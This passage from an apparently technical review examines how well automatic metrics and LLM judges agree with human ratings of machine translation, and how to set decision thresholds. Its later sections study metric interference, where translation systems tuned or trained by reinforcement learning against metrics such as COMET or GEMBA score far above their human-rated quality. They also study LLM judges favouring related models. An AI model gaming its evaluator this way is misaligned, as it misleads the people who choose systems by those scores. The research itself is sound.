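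The human rankings were also unstable. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 100 documents and ranked the systems by the human scores on each. The two rankings agreed with a τ of at most 0.80 to 0.85, which means they ordered at least 8% to 10% of pairs differently. Most of those pairs were presumably close systems. Much of this chance variation can be avoided with metrics, because they can be run on all 11,490 documents in the test set. Doing so cut the variance of the metrics' system scores by about 99%. Deutsch and colleagues recommend this, but they note that there are too few human judgements to easily reach a definite conclusion about close pairs.

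### A less simple curve for stories

Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, tested 72 automatic metrics on stories that ten systems wrote from the same 96 prompts. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The researchers excluded the human-written stories, which scored far above the rest, and calculated the correlations between the metrics and the human ratings for all ten systems, then the best nine, and so on down to the best four.

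For four of the six criteria, agreement fell as the first few systems were removed, then rose again as the number remaining approached four. For relevance, it rose throughout. Chhun and colleagues infer that metrics can compare a small group of systems if all are competitive in quality. This would contradict the two-stage rule, which implies that metrics do worst on such a group.

However, the upturn may be an artefact. Their curves show the absolute value of r, so a metric that ranks systems in exactly the wrong order looks as good as one that ranks them correctly. Even for a metric unrelated to human judgement, the average absolute value of r is about 0.27 with ten systems and 0.50 with four, so the curve can rise at the end without any metric becoming more accurate.

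The human scores could not support a firm ranking of four systems either. On coherence, the best four averaged 3.31, 3.29, 3.22 and 3.22, each with a 95% margin of about 0.15. Agreement among the three raters was also limited, with reliability coefficients from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, where 1 is perfect. A metric's correlation with the order of those four systems therefore largely reflects chance. The result for stories is a reason to distrust curves that end at four systems, but only weak evidence about how metrics behave on close systems.

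### How much of the fall is the metric's fault

Some of the fall in correlation is arithmetic. Suppose that metric scores follow human scores in a straight line, with an error of the same typical size for every system. If the correlation is r over all systems, and the human scores in a smaller group have only u times the original spread, then the correlation in that group is

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

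If a metric has a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings over all systems, the correlation would fall to 0.61 in a group with a quarter of the spread, and to 0.29 in a group with a tenth. It falls because the differences between systems are smaller while the metric's error stays the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Range restriction can lower the correlation among leading systems because their quality varies so little, so a low correlation there does not show that the metric is less accurate for good systems than for poor ones. The low correlation still matters to a team choosing between two leaders, because the metric's ranking of a close pair is no more reliable when range restriction is the cause.

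Human error is a separate matter, because it makes the metric look worse than it is. Suppose that people order a pair correctly with probability h and the metric does so with probability a, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured agreement is

a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If people are right on 75% of a group of close pairs and the metric is right on 85%, the two agree on only 67.5% of the pairs. Even a perfect metric would agree with people on 75%.

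Both explanations can be tested with data that Kocmi and colleagues collected at Microsoft. Between 2018 and early 2021, bilingual annotators gave 2.3 million ratings to the outputs of 4,380 translation systems, covering 232 translation directions. In each comparison, people rated the systems on the same sentences, usually around 500. The data include 3,344 pairs of systems, far more than WMT could supply.

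Kocmi and colleagues grouped pairs of systems by the p-value of the difference between their human scores. They report accuracy for all pairs, for pairs that differed significantly at various thresholds, and for an intermediate band of p-values. Subtracting the significant pairs from the total gives the figures for pairs that people could not separate.

| Human p-value | Pairs | COMET | BERTScore | chrF | BLEU |
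|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 541 | 90.6% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Above 0.05 | 1,627 | 70% | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| All pairs | 3,344 | 83.4% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 74.6% |

The intermediate band is the most informative because its gaps are smaller than those in the top row, but human ratings still ordered the systems reliably. For every pair in the band, the chance that people had the order right is at least about 95%, estimated from the difference in human scores and its standard error. Noise in the human ratings can therefore explain only a few percentage points of disagreement, yet BLEU disagreed with people on 26% of these pairs and COMET on 9%. If the annotators were unbiased, most of that disagreement comes from errors in the metrics.

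Noise in the human judgments matters much more on the pairs above 0.05. If true gaps of all sizes are about equally common in that range, people were right on roughly 80% of pairs, so even a perfect metric could have agreed with them no more often than that. COMET's 70% agreement is closer to this ceiling than to the 50% expected by chance, so it understates COMET's accuracy on close pairs.

The same table can show whether metrics make larger errors when systems are close. If COMET's typical error were the same on every pair, at the size that produces 90.6% agreement in the intermediate band, agreement on the pairs that people could not separate would be about 68%. This assumes normally distributed errors and evenly spread gaps. The actual figure is 70%. For BLEU, the same calculation predicts 60%, which is also the actual figure. The calculation is rough, but it gives no sign that these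 metrics become less precise on close pairs. Smaller gaps and noisier human labels are enough to explain the fall in agreement.

Mathur and colleagues compared the decisions of five metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems and found that more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five. The metrics may have the same bias, perhaps because they all compare a translation with the same reference, or the human ranking may be wrong. Kocmi and colleagues leave both possibilities open for the roughly nine pairs where even COMET disagreed with people despite a human p-value below 0.001.

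Screening can also distort these accuracy figures. Microsoft's developers used BLEU to guide their work and normally sent a new model to annotators only if its BLEU score had improved. Among pairs that people could separate, BLEU matched human judgments in 99.4% of 161 comparisons between successive internal models, and COMET did in 98.1%. In 246 comparisons between an internal model and an outside system, which the developers had not screened with BLEU, BLEU's accuracy was 90.7% and COMET's was 98.4%.

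Kocmi and colleagues think the developers had probably discarded models that people would have preferred, though preselected pairs may also have been easier for every metric. Likewise, a team that applies the two-stage rule will miss a metric's worst mistakes if it measures the metric's accuracy only on systems it selected using that metric.

### Results from WMT's 2025 and 2026 competitions

WMT replaced pairwise accuracy with SPA in 2024. In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on 16 language pairs, with around twenty systems in each. The table gives the average SPA for some of these metrics. TASER-Ref is a prompt for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The last row is a control model that predicts quality from the source text alone, without the translation.

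| Metric | 14 language pairs with references | Same pairs, systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics | 2 language pairs without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.725 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.738 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| GEMBA-V2 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.764 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | – |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | – |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.583 |
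| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | – |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.517 |
| Source text only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

The control, an uninformative metric, scored about 0.5, so CometKiwi was barely useful on these data. The best LLM judges were clearly ahead of BLEU but still disagreed with people on roughly one pair in seven. Newer models have since replaced all of these judges. Lavie and colleagues also calculated ordinary pairwise accuracy, which was nearly the same as SPA for most metrics and identical, at 0.849, for GPT-4.1. SPA was better at distinguishing the metrics from each other, sorting them into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

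COMET had been the most accurate metric in Microsoft's data, but COMET-22 ranked below BLEU here, partly because some translation systems had used metrics of this kind in training. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have done so, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET-22's agreement with people rose by 0.06 and matched BLEU's. The test was also harder than in earlier years, with longer passages, a wider range of languages and source texts chosen for their difficulty.

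Results varied considerably between languages. GPT-4.1's SPA was 0.12 lower on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, than on the other fourteen. The quality of the reference made a large difference for metrics that compare a translation with one. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In the first group, people ranked the human reference above every system. In the second, which consisted of English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, they ranked it around the middle. Average SPA was about 0.15 lower in the second group for both BLEU and chrF, but only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1. Several smaller LLM judges, which did not use the reference, scored up to 0.20 higher in the second group.

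Poor references are a plausible cause, but the systems may also have been closer in quality, since translation into widely used languages such as Russian, Chinese and German tends to be good. In that case, BLEU and chrF would have done worse even with perfect references.

These averages are a weak guide to how well metrics rank the top systems in each language pair. Twenty systems form 190 pairs of systems, only ten of which are among the top five. A metric could get all ten wrong and still reach a pairwise accuracy of 95%. At 85% accuracy, it makes about 28 errors, which could easily include all ten. WMT also tried to select systems of varied quality, which adds pairs that are easy to rank.

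WMT asked people to judge only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. This uses annotators' time well, but agreement may be higher on those inputs than on ordinary text, where many translations are nearly identical.

The 0.85 doesn't have to be compared with a perfect 1, because human raters don't fully agree with each other either. Most of the 2025 translations received two sets of human ratings, partly so that one set could be scored against the other as if it were a metric, but the second set arrived too late for the main analysis. In Proietti and colleagues' comparison, ESA annotators had an SPA of only 0.80. The best automatic judges of 2025 may therefore agree with one group of annotators about as well as another group would, although the languages and protocols differ too much for a direct comparison.

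The 2026 competition covered 21 language pairs and changed the source of its human scores to contrastive ESA, in which annotators see translations side by side (WMT, 2026). The title of the findings, listed in the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, gives the main conclusion: "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". A team may therefore be able to run the first stage with a small model on its own computers. Any change in agreement since 2025 will be hard to interpret, though. If seeing translations side by side helps annotators order close systems more reliably, measured agreement can rise even if the metrics have not improved.

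## Deciding how large a metric difference is large enough

A team using the two-stage rule needs a threshold for how large a metric difference must be before it chooses between two systems without human evaluation. Translation researchers long relied on a rule of thumb that people would notice a gain of about 2 BLEU points. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, suggest that the rule may go back to a 2004 experiment on test-set size. When the true difference was at least 2 or 3 BLEU points, 300 sentences were enough to pick the same winner as 30,000. But the winner was chosen by BLEU at both sizes, so the experiment could not show what people would notice.

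A better threshold comes from past evaluations in which people and the metric scored the same systems.

### Calibrating a threshold

The team starts by collecting pairs of systems from those evaluations. For each pair, it records the size of the metric difference and whether people also preferred the system with the better metric score. The pairs should resemble the comparisons the team expects to make and include some that were chosen without using the metric.

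The team then estimates how the probability of agreement rises with the metric difference. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, did this with 6,530 pairs from an enlarged version of Microsoft's collection, covering 94 languages. For each size of difference, they took the 300 nearest pairs and calculated how often people agreed with the metric. Even with 300 pairs, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points. To smooth out the fluctuations, they fitted the curve

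f(x) = φ₁ / (1 + e^(−φ₂x))

where x is the metric difference, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ₂ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Their published thresholds for BLEU imply that φ₁ is about 0.88 and φ₂ about 1. A 2-point difference then gives 0.88/(1 + e⁻²), or about 77% agreement, and no difference, however large, gives more than 88%.

The threshold depends on the choice of curve. Kocmi and colleagues chose this one because it looked similar to the data and leveled off. At a difference of zero, it gives 44% agreement for BLEU, which is worse than guessing, so its lower end is not meaningful. The curve reaches 80% agreement at 2.34 BLEU points, but the unsmoothed data reached 80% only at about 3.5.

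Lo and colleagues used isotonic regression, which assumes only that the probability never falls as the difference grows. If the agreement rates in four successive groups of equal size are 55%, 70%, 66% and 80%, isotonic regression replaces the middle two with their average, 68%, and leaves the others unchanged. The fitted curve is a series of steps, and when data are scarce, a few pairs can shift a step substantially.

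With the curve in hand, the team chooses the error rate it will tolerate and reads off the threshold. These are some of the values from *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, with all metrics on a scale of 0 to 100. (Some software reports COMET on a scale of 0 to 1, where 0.56 points is 0.0056.)

| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
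| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 95% | never | never | 1.53 | 1.18 |

A team that tolerates one disagreement in ten would need a COMET-22 difference of 0.94 and could not use BLEU at all. The percentages apply to pairs right at the threshold. Larger differences are more reliable, so the average error among all pairs that pass is lower. Human error makes agreement slightly lower than accuracy. If people order 95% of pairs correctly, with errors independent of the metric's, 80% agreement means the metric is right about 83% of the time.

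Finally, the team tests the threshold on pairs that it did not use to fit the curve. Kocmi and colleagues used 1,414 pairs from WMT's 2022 and 2023 competitions. Agreement rose with the predicted values, but it was higher than predicted for COMET-22 and much lower for an older reference-free version of COMET. They therefore claim only that a difference of 0.56 COMET-22 points is about as reliable as one of 2.34 BLEU points, not that it will give 80% agreement everywhere.

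A fair test holds out every pair that involves a given system, because a metric that overrates one system will make related errors on all its pairs. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a team would need at least 59 independent held-out pairs with no disagreements.

### False acceptances and false rejections

A threshold produces a false acceptance when the metric difference passes it but people find no improvement or prefer the other system, and a false rejection when the metric difference falls short but people find a real difference between the systems.

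Mathur and colleagues ran significance tests on the metric scores and human scores for 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 competition, and counted how often the two disagreed. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still found one system significantly better in half of the pairs. When the BLEU difference was significant but under 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half. Even between 3 and 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality.

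A journal reviewer who required a BLEU gain large enough to avoid false acceptances would reject most real improvements. Avoiding false rejections would require accepting gains too small to mean anything. Mathur and colleagues found fewer errors with chrF, YiSi-1 and a trained metric called ESIM, and the real differences these metrics missed were smaller. They still thought any threshold would be either too strict to avoid false rejections or too lenient to avoid false acceptances.

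The two-stage rule makes this dilemma less severe. When the metric difference between two systems is below the threshold, human judges compare them. This evaluation costs money, but it keeps a good system from being rejected just because its metric gain is small. A team can therefore set a stricter threshold than a reviewer who has only metric scores. This advantage disappears if the team also uses the threshold to screen out systems, because human judges never see the ones it drops.

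Screening many systems also calls for a higher threshold than comparing two, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary pairs will be too low. The top scorer among many systems is likely to be one whose score is inflated by bias. If twenty systems are equally good and the metric bias between any two of them has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score is expected to exceed the mean by about 2.6 points from bias alone.

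### What a threshold predicts

Published thresholds differ partly because they predict different events. Kocmi and colleagues asked whether people would put two systems in the same order as the metric, while Lo and colleagues asked whether people would find a statistically significant difference, which is harder to achieve. In Lo and colleagues' data, from WMT's 2019 to 2022 competitions, the chance that human evaluation found a significant difference was 56% when systems differed by 2 BLEU points, 70% at 5 points and 91% at 10.

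The organisers of WMT's metrics competition repeated this analysis in 2024 with MQM scores. They found that a BLEU difference had to reach 5.4 points for English–German, and about 11 for English–Spanish, for there to be an 80% chance that the human scores differed significantly. They also calculated how large a difference had to be for an 80% chance that the metric's own scores differed significantly. The table shows their English–German figures beside the threshold for agreement on order.

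| What happens with 80% probability | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| The metric difference is significant (English–German) | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| People put the systems in the same order (94 languages) | 2.34 | 0.56 |
| People find a significant difference (English–German) | 5.4 | 1.8 |

The middle row comes from different data, so only the broad pattern is informative. A researcher who reads "80% confidence" without checking which event it refers to could misjudge the BLEU difference needed by a factor of five.

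The top and bottom rows also depend on sample size. In the earlier example with 600 human judgements per system, the difference between two averages had a standard error of 1.4 points, so a true gap of 2.8 points would produce a significant result about half the time. With 2,400 judgements per system, it would produce one 98% of the time. The same metric difference between the same systems would then go with a significant human result far more often.

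*Navigating the Metrics Maze* also objects that the method of Lo and colleagues does not penalise a metric for favouring one system when people prefer the other. When the human preference is significant, this is the worst error a metric can make.

For the two-stage rule, it is usually better to predict whether the metric and human raters will rank the systems in the same order than whether the human difference will be significant. The team has to choose one of the systems, so a metric that correctly identifies the better one is useful even if a human evaluation would have been too small to confirm the difference. A team that wants to claim publicly that people prefer its system should use the threshold for a significant human difference, and preferably run the human evaluation as well.

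### Why a significant metric difference is not enough

Many researchers skip calibration and accept any statistically significant metric difference. Significance testing does remove many errors. In the 2021 Microsoft data, Kocmi and colleagues found that counting only significant differences raised COMET's agreement with people from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%.

Their figures imply that COMET's difference was significant for about 2,165 of the 3,344 pairs. A team using significance as its threshold would have used COMET to decide those pairs, disagreeing with human judges on about 106, and sent the other 1,180 or so to human evaluation. With BLEU, it would have decided about 1,965 pairs and disagreed with human judges on about 325. A large BLEU difference did not guarantee agreement either. On the 203 pairs where people significantly preferred one system and BLEU favored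 the other, the median BLEU difference was 1.3 points.

These results depend on the size of the test sets, which averaged about 1,000 sentences. Larger test sets make smaller differences significant, but they do not reduce metric bias. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that bias has a standard deviation of 2 points and that the item-level differences in metric score have a standard deviation of 20. The table shows how often two equally good systems would differ significantly on the metric.

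| Items scored | Smallest significant difference | False significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 points | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 85% |

An unbiased metric would produce a false result 5% of the time, whatever the size of the test set. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* compares three pairs of systems from WMT's 2023 competition on test sets of increasing size. The average CometKiwi difference for each pair stayed about the same, but its p-value kept falling.

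Confidence intervals have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues built 95% intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, and because of this weakness, only about 30% of them contained the true difference in human evaluation.

If the model above holds, coverage of 30% means that the judge's bias was typically about five times its standard error. Scoring four times as many items would halve the standard error and cut the coverage to about 15%. An interval can miss the true difference and still rank the systems correctly, as when the true difference is 6 points and the judge's interval runs from 2 to 3, so 30% coverage does not mean that GEMBA chose the wrong system 70% of the time. But the team cannot treat the interval as evidence of how far apart the systems are, or assume that the order is correct because the interval excludes zero.

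A team should act on a metric difference only if it is statistically significant and exceeds a threshold calibrated on human judgements. The significance test guards against chance differences in a small sample, and the threshold allows for bias in the metric.

### Weighing a wrong choice against the cost of human evaluation

Nothing about 80% or 95% makes it the right level of agreement for every decision. Let q be the probability that the metric's order is right, h the probability that a human evaluation would be right, C the cost of choosing the worse system and K the cost of the human evaluation. If the team follows the metric, its expected cost is (1 − q) × C. If it pays for human evaluation and follows the result, its expected cost is K + (1 − h) × C. Human evaluation is worth the money when

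q < h − K/C

In the Microsoft evaluations, people usually rated about 500 sentences from each system, or 1,000 translations for a pair of systems. If each rating costs 50 cents, a price invented for this example, K is $500. The example also assumes that people choose the better system 95% of the time, and it uses the agreement rates from Kocmi and colleagues as the metric's accuracy.

| Cost of a wrong choice | Accuracy needed to skip human evaluation | BLEU threshold | COMET-22 threshold | Decision when COMET-22 differs by 0.56 |
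|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 45% | any difference | any difference | follow the metric |
| $2,000 | 70% | 1.39 | 0.35 | follow the metric |
| $5,000 | 85% | 3.35 | 0.71 | pay for human evaluation |
| $10,000 | 90% | never | 0.94 | pay for human evaluation |

At a difference of 0.56, COMET-22 is right about 80% of the time. If a wrong choice costs $10,000, following the metric has an expected cost of $2,000, compared with $1,000 for human evaluation ($500 for the ratings plus a 5% chance of losing $10,000). If a wrong choice costs $2,000, the expected costs are $400 and $600, so the team should follow the metric. If it costs $1,000, even a coin toss has a lower expected cost ($500) than human evaluation ($550).

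In this example, human evaluation is at most 95% accurate, so the required accuracy never exceeds that, however expensive a mistake would be. A COMET-22 difference above 1.53 would therefore always be enough.

The assumption of 95% is generous for close pairs. If people were right 75% of the time, a team facing a $10,000 loss would need only 70% accuracy from the metric, and the COMET-22 threshold would fall from 0.94 to 0.35, because less accurate human evaluation is worth less money. The team could collect more ratings to raise h, but this would also raise K.

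The harm from a wrong choice also depends on how much worse the chosen system is. Picking the worse of two nearly equal systems does little harm, so a single value of C overstates the risk at small metric differences. The calibration data can show how much quality a mistake usually loses at a given metric difference, measured as the average gap in human scores among the past pairs that the metric ordered wrongly. Replacing a working system may also be riskier than keeping it, in which case choosing the new system should require a larger metric difference than keeping the old one.

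### Where thresholds fail to transfer

A threshold from one set of evaluations may be wrong for another. In both 2023 and 2024, WMT's organisers calculated the metric differences needed for an 80% chance of a significant difference in MQM scores.

| Language pair | Year | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2023 | 11 | 3.0 |
| English–German | 2024 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| English–Spanish | 2024 | 11 | 1.7 |
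| Hebrew–English | 2023 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese–English | 2023 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 2024 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

BLEU's threshold varies by a factor of eight and COMET's by a little over two. For English–German, both fell by at least 40% in a year, even though the organisers had switched to a stricter significance test, which would normally raise them. The test sets and systems had also changed.

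Some of this variation comes from having too few systems. The organisers checked each threshold by leaving out one system at a time and calculating how often people found a significant difference when the threshold predicted one. For BLEU on English–Spanish, the results ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 11-point figure deserves little trust. For COMET-22 in 2024, the lowest results were 50% to 60%, well below the intended 80%. The organisers considered most thresholds reliable, though not BLEU's, and warned against using any of them in place of human evaluation.

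Lo and colleagues found that the threshold also varies with the target language, the type of text and the method of human evaluation. The BLEU difference needed for an 80% chance of a significant human difference was 8.0 points for translation into English but 3.6 for translation into a group of languages with alphabetic scripts, including German, Russian and Hausa. In the 2022 data, it was 10 points for news and 23 for e-commerce text. It also rose from 5.5 to 12.9 when MQM replaced direct assessment as the human standard. A team working on a new language has little basis for choosing a threshold, since even in 2025 Lavie and colleagues called robustness across languages a major challenge for metrics.

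How large a difference is large enough also depends on how the systems are related. In the enlarged Microsoft data, a gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with human judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other. When different teams had built the two systems, agreement was about 55%, barely better than chance. CometKiwi was much less affected. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* recommends never using BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems, so no BLEU threshold is suitable for choosing among products from several companies. A threshold based on ordinary systems also doesn't hold for a system that its developers have tuned to the metric.

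Stronger systems can make an old threshold too lenient even if the metric is as accurate as before. Suppose that the true gaps among the systems a team compares have a standard deviation of τ, and that metric bias has a standard deviation of s_B. If both are normally distributed around zero and sampling noise is negligible, a metric difference of d has the right sign with probability

Φ(d × τ / (s_B × √(τ² + s_B²)))

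With s_B at 2 points, a 3-point metric difference identifies the better system 92% of the time when τ is 5 points, but only 75% of the time when τ is 1. A small τ means that most systems are nearly equal, so a large metric difference is more likely to come from bias. A threshold calibrated on systems of widely varying quality will therefore produce too many errors when used to compare today's leading systems.

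The Microsoft data may show this effect. CometKiwi's agreement with people fell from 84.3% of the pairs evaluated from 2019 to 2021 to 74.5% of those from 2022 and 2023, and BLEU's fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the newer systems may have been closer in quality, but the test sets also covered more kinds of text and the human evaluation protocol had changed. Almost none of the systems were based on large language models, so it is uncertain whether these thresholds apply to current translation systems.

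*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) compared alternative translations of the same source text and found that metrics were insensitive to subtle differences in quality, especially when the translations were good and similar. If this also holds for system averages, a given metric difference could reflect a larger difference in quality between two strong systems than between two weak ones, though bias would still make it less certain. Kocmi and colleagues lacked the data to test whether, for example, a rise from 60 to 61 BLEU is as reliable as one from 20 to 21.

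A team can detect such failures only if it keeps checking its threshold. Each time the languages, texts or systems change, it can send human judges a few pairs of systems whose metric difference exceeds the threshold, and add the results to its calibration data. If the judges prefer the system the metric scored lower more often than the tolerated error rate, the team should raise the threshold or stop using the metric for those comparisons.

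## When a large metric difference is misleading

A calibrated threshold accounts for the bias a metric has usually shown on past systems. The threshold fails when developers have used the metric, or a similar one, to build one of the systems being compared. That system's outputs then consistently score too high, so it can lead by far more than the threshold without being better. Large false leads can also arise when an LLM judge scores a related model's outputs, or when a metric scores a language it was never trained on.

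### How a metric's errors get into a system

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem metric interference. It is most direct when a system generates several candidate translations of each input and uses a metric to pick one. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a metric that needs no reference, such as CometKiwi, scores each candidate against the source text, and the system outputs the highest scorer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. It compares each candidate with all the others, treating each in turn as the reference, and outputs the candidate with the best average score.

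The highest-scoring candidate is usually a good translation, but it also tends to be one that the metric overrates. Suppose that the candidates for one input vary in true quality with a standard deviation of σ_q, and that the metric's errors on them have a standard deviation of σ_e. If both are normally distributed and independent, choosing the top scorer raises the metric score by an average of

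c × √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

but raises true quality by only

c × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where c depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.87 for 20. With σ_q at 3 points and σ_e at 4, the metric score rises by 9.3 points and quality by 3.4. The other 6 points are error. If a rival without re-ranking is 5 points better than the original system, it is still 1.6 points better after the re-ranking, but the metric puts it 4.3 points behind.

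Pombal and colleagues measured the effect on English–Chinese translation by comparing MBR decoding over 20 candidates with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. They used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation. BLEURT is another trained metric, and lower MetricX scores are better here.

| Metric used to choose | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
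|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. By the Microsoft thresholds, each of those differences should agree with human judgments at least 90% of the time, yet they favor opposite systems. COMET-22 may well be right, since earlier studies found that people prefer MBR translations to greedy ones. But the size of the COMET-22 difference no longer indicates how likely that is.

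Interference during training is less direct. Developers can keep only the training examples that a metric scores highly, or use its scores to reward a model's outputs. Pombal and colleagues tested filtering by training a small model three times, each time on 80,000 examples that a different metric had selected from a pool of 10 million. On nearly every metric, all three models scored higher than one trained on a random sample, so the filtering probably helped. However, each metric gave its highest score to the model whose training data it had selected, so their scores could not show which filter was best.

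### Unbabel-Tower70B and Shy-hunyuan-MT

In WMT's 2024 evaluation, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human evaluation placed it among the winners in only eight. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) think this was probably because the system used COMET for MBR decoding and the organisers also used COMET for the ranking. According to Pombal and colleagues, the ranking combined MetricX with CometKiwi, a member of the COMET family. If so, ranking with a close relative of the metric used for decoding was enough to cause the discrepancy.

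The table compares the system that scored highest on automatic metrics each year with the one that human evaluators rated highest. The 2025 figures leave out human translations and count only the 16 language pairs that people judged.

| Year and system | First in automatic ranking | In the winning group with people |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: Unbabel-Tower70B | 11 of 11 pairs | 8 of 11 |
| 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
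| 2025: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 15 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The 2024 error was mild, since Unbabel-Tower70B was still the best of the participants' systems. The 2025 error was larger. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, using XCOMET-XXL and the LLM judge GEMBA, run on DeepSeek V3, as the reward. AutoRank, the organisers' combined automatic score, included a smaller version of XCOMET and a GEMBA prompt run on two other models. In their 2025 findings, Kocmi and colleagues suggest this overlap may have caused the discrepancy.

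The table shows both English–Japanese rankings for the ten systems with the best AutoRank, where 1 is best. A rank range of 8–12 means that the human scores could not separate the system from others in those places. A human translation came first, with a score of 89.2.

| System | AutoRank | Human score | Human rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| In2x | 2.3 | 77.8 | 9–16 |
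| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 83.7 | 5–6 |
| Wenyiil | 3.0 | 84.4 | 3–6 |
| KIKIS | 3.2 | 76.2 | 13–16 |
| Algharb | 3.3 | 85.7 | 2–6 |
| CommandA-WMT | 3.7 | 82.2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.7 | 79.3 | 8–13 |
| Mistral-Medium | 5.5 | 84.8 | 2–5 |

The widest AutoRank gap between neighbouring systems is between Shy-hunyuan-MT and In2x. A team applying the two-stage rule would therefore have been most confident about first place, but the automatic ranking was wrong there by at least six places, not counting the human translation. Mistral-Medium, tenth on AutoRank, was statistically tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

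Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, especially for one with only 7 billion parameters. In English–Korean, it had the best human score of any machine system. On six of the 14 language pairs that people scored with ESA, it was within 2 points of the best system. It trailed the best system by 8.5 points in English–Estonian, 14.4 in English–Icelandic and 73.8 in English–Egyptian Arabic. AutoRank put it first in all of these, so a system that AutoRank ranked first could be nearly tied for best in human evaluation or fail completely.

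The Egyptian Arabic results show which metrics were responsible. The individual metric scores come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Higher is better in every row except AutoRank.

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.8 | −7.6 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.552 |
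| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| AutoRank | 1.0 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| People | 3.2 | 77.0 | 60.6 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead, while both LLM judges put it behind. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that metrics are likely to miss if they aren't given the target language. The judges' prompt named the language, which may be why they got the order right, but they still gave about 75 points to translations that people scored near zero. Metric-based training probably isn't the whole explanation, because people gave the commercial service ONLINE-B a score of only 1.7.

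### LLM judges and related models

An LLM judge shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs, or those of a related model, higher than their quality deserves. Pombal and colleagues cite several 2024 studies that found this, including one on translation. A judge ranking its own model first does not prove self-preference, because that model may be the best.

*Hy-MT3* reports two sets of translation scores. One averages the scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, and the other comes from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows average scores for six leading models, all with reasoning turned on.

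| System | DeepSeek and Qwen judges | GPT-OSS judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.45 | 82.56 |
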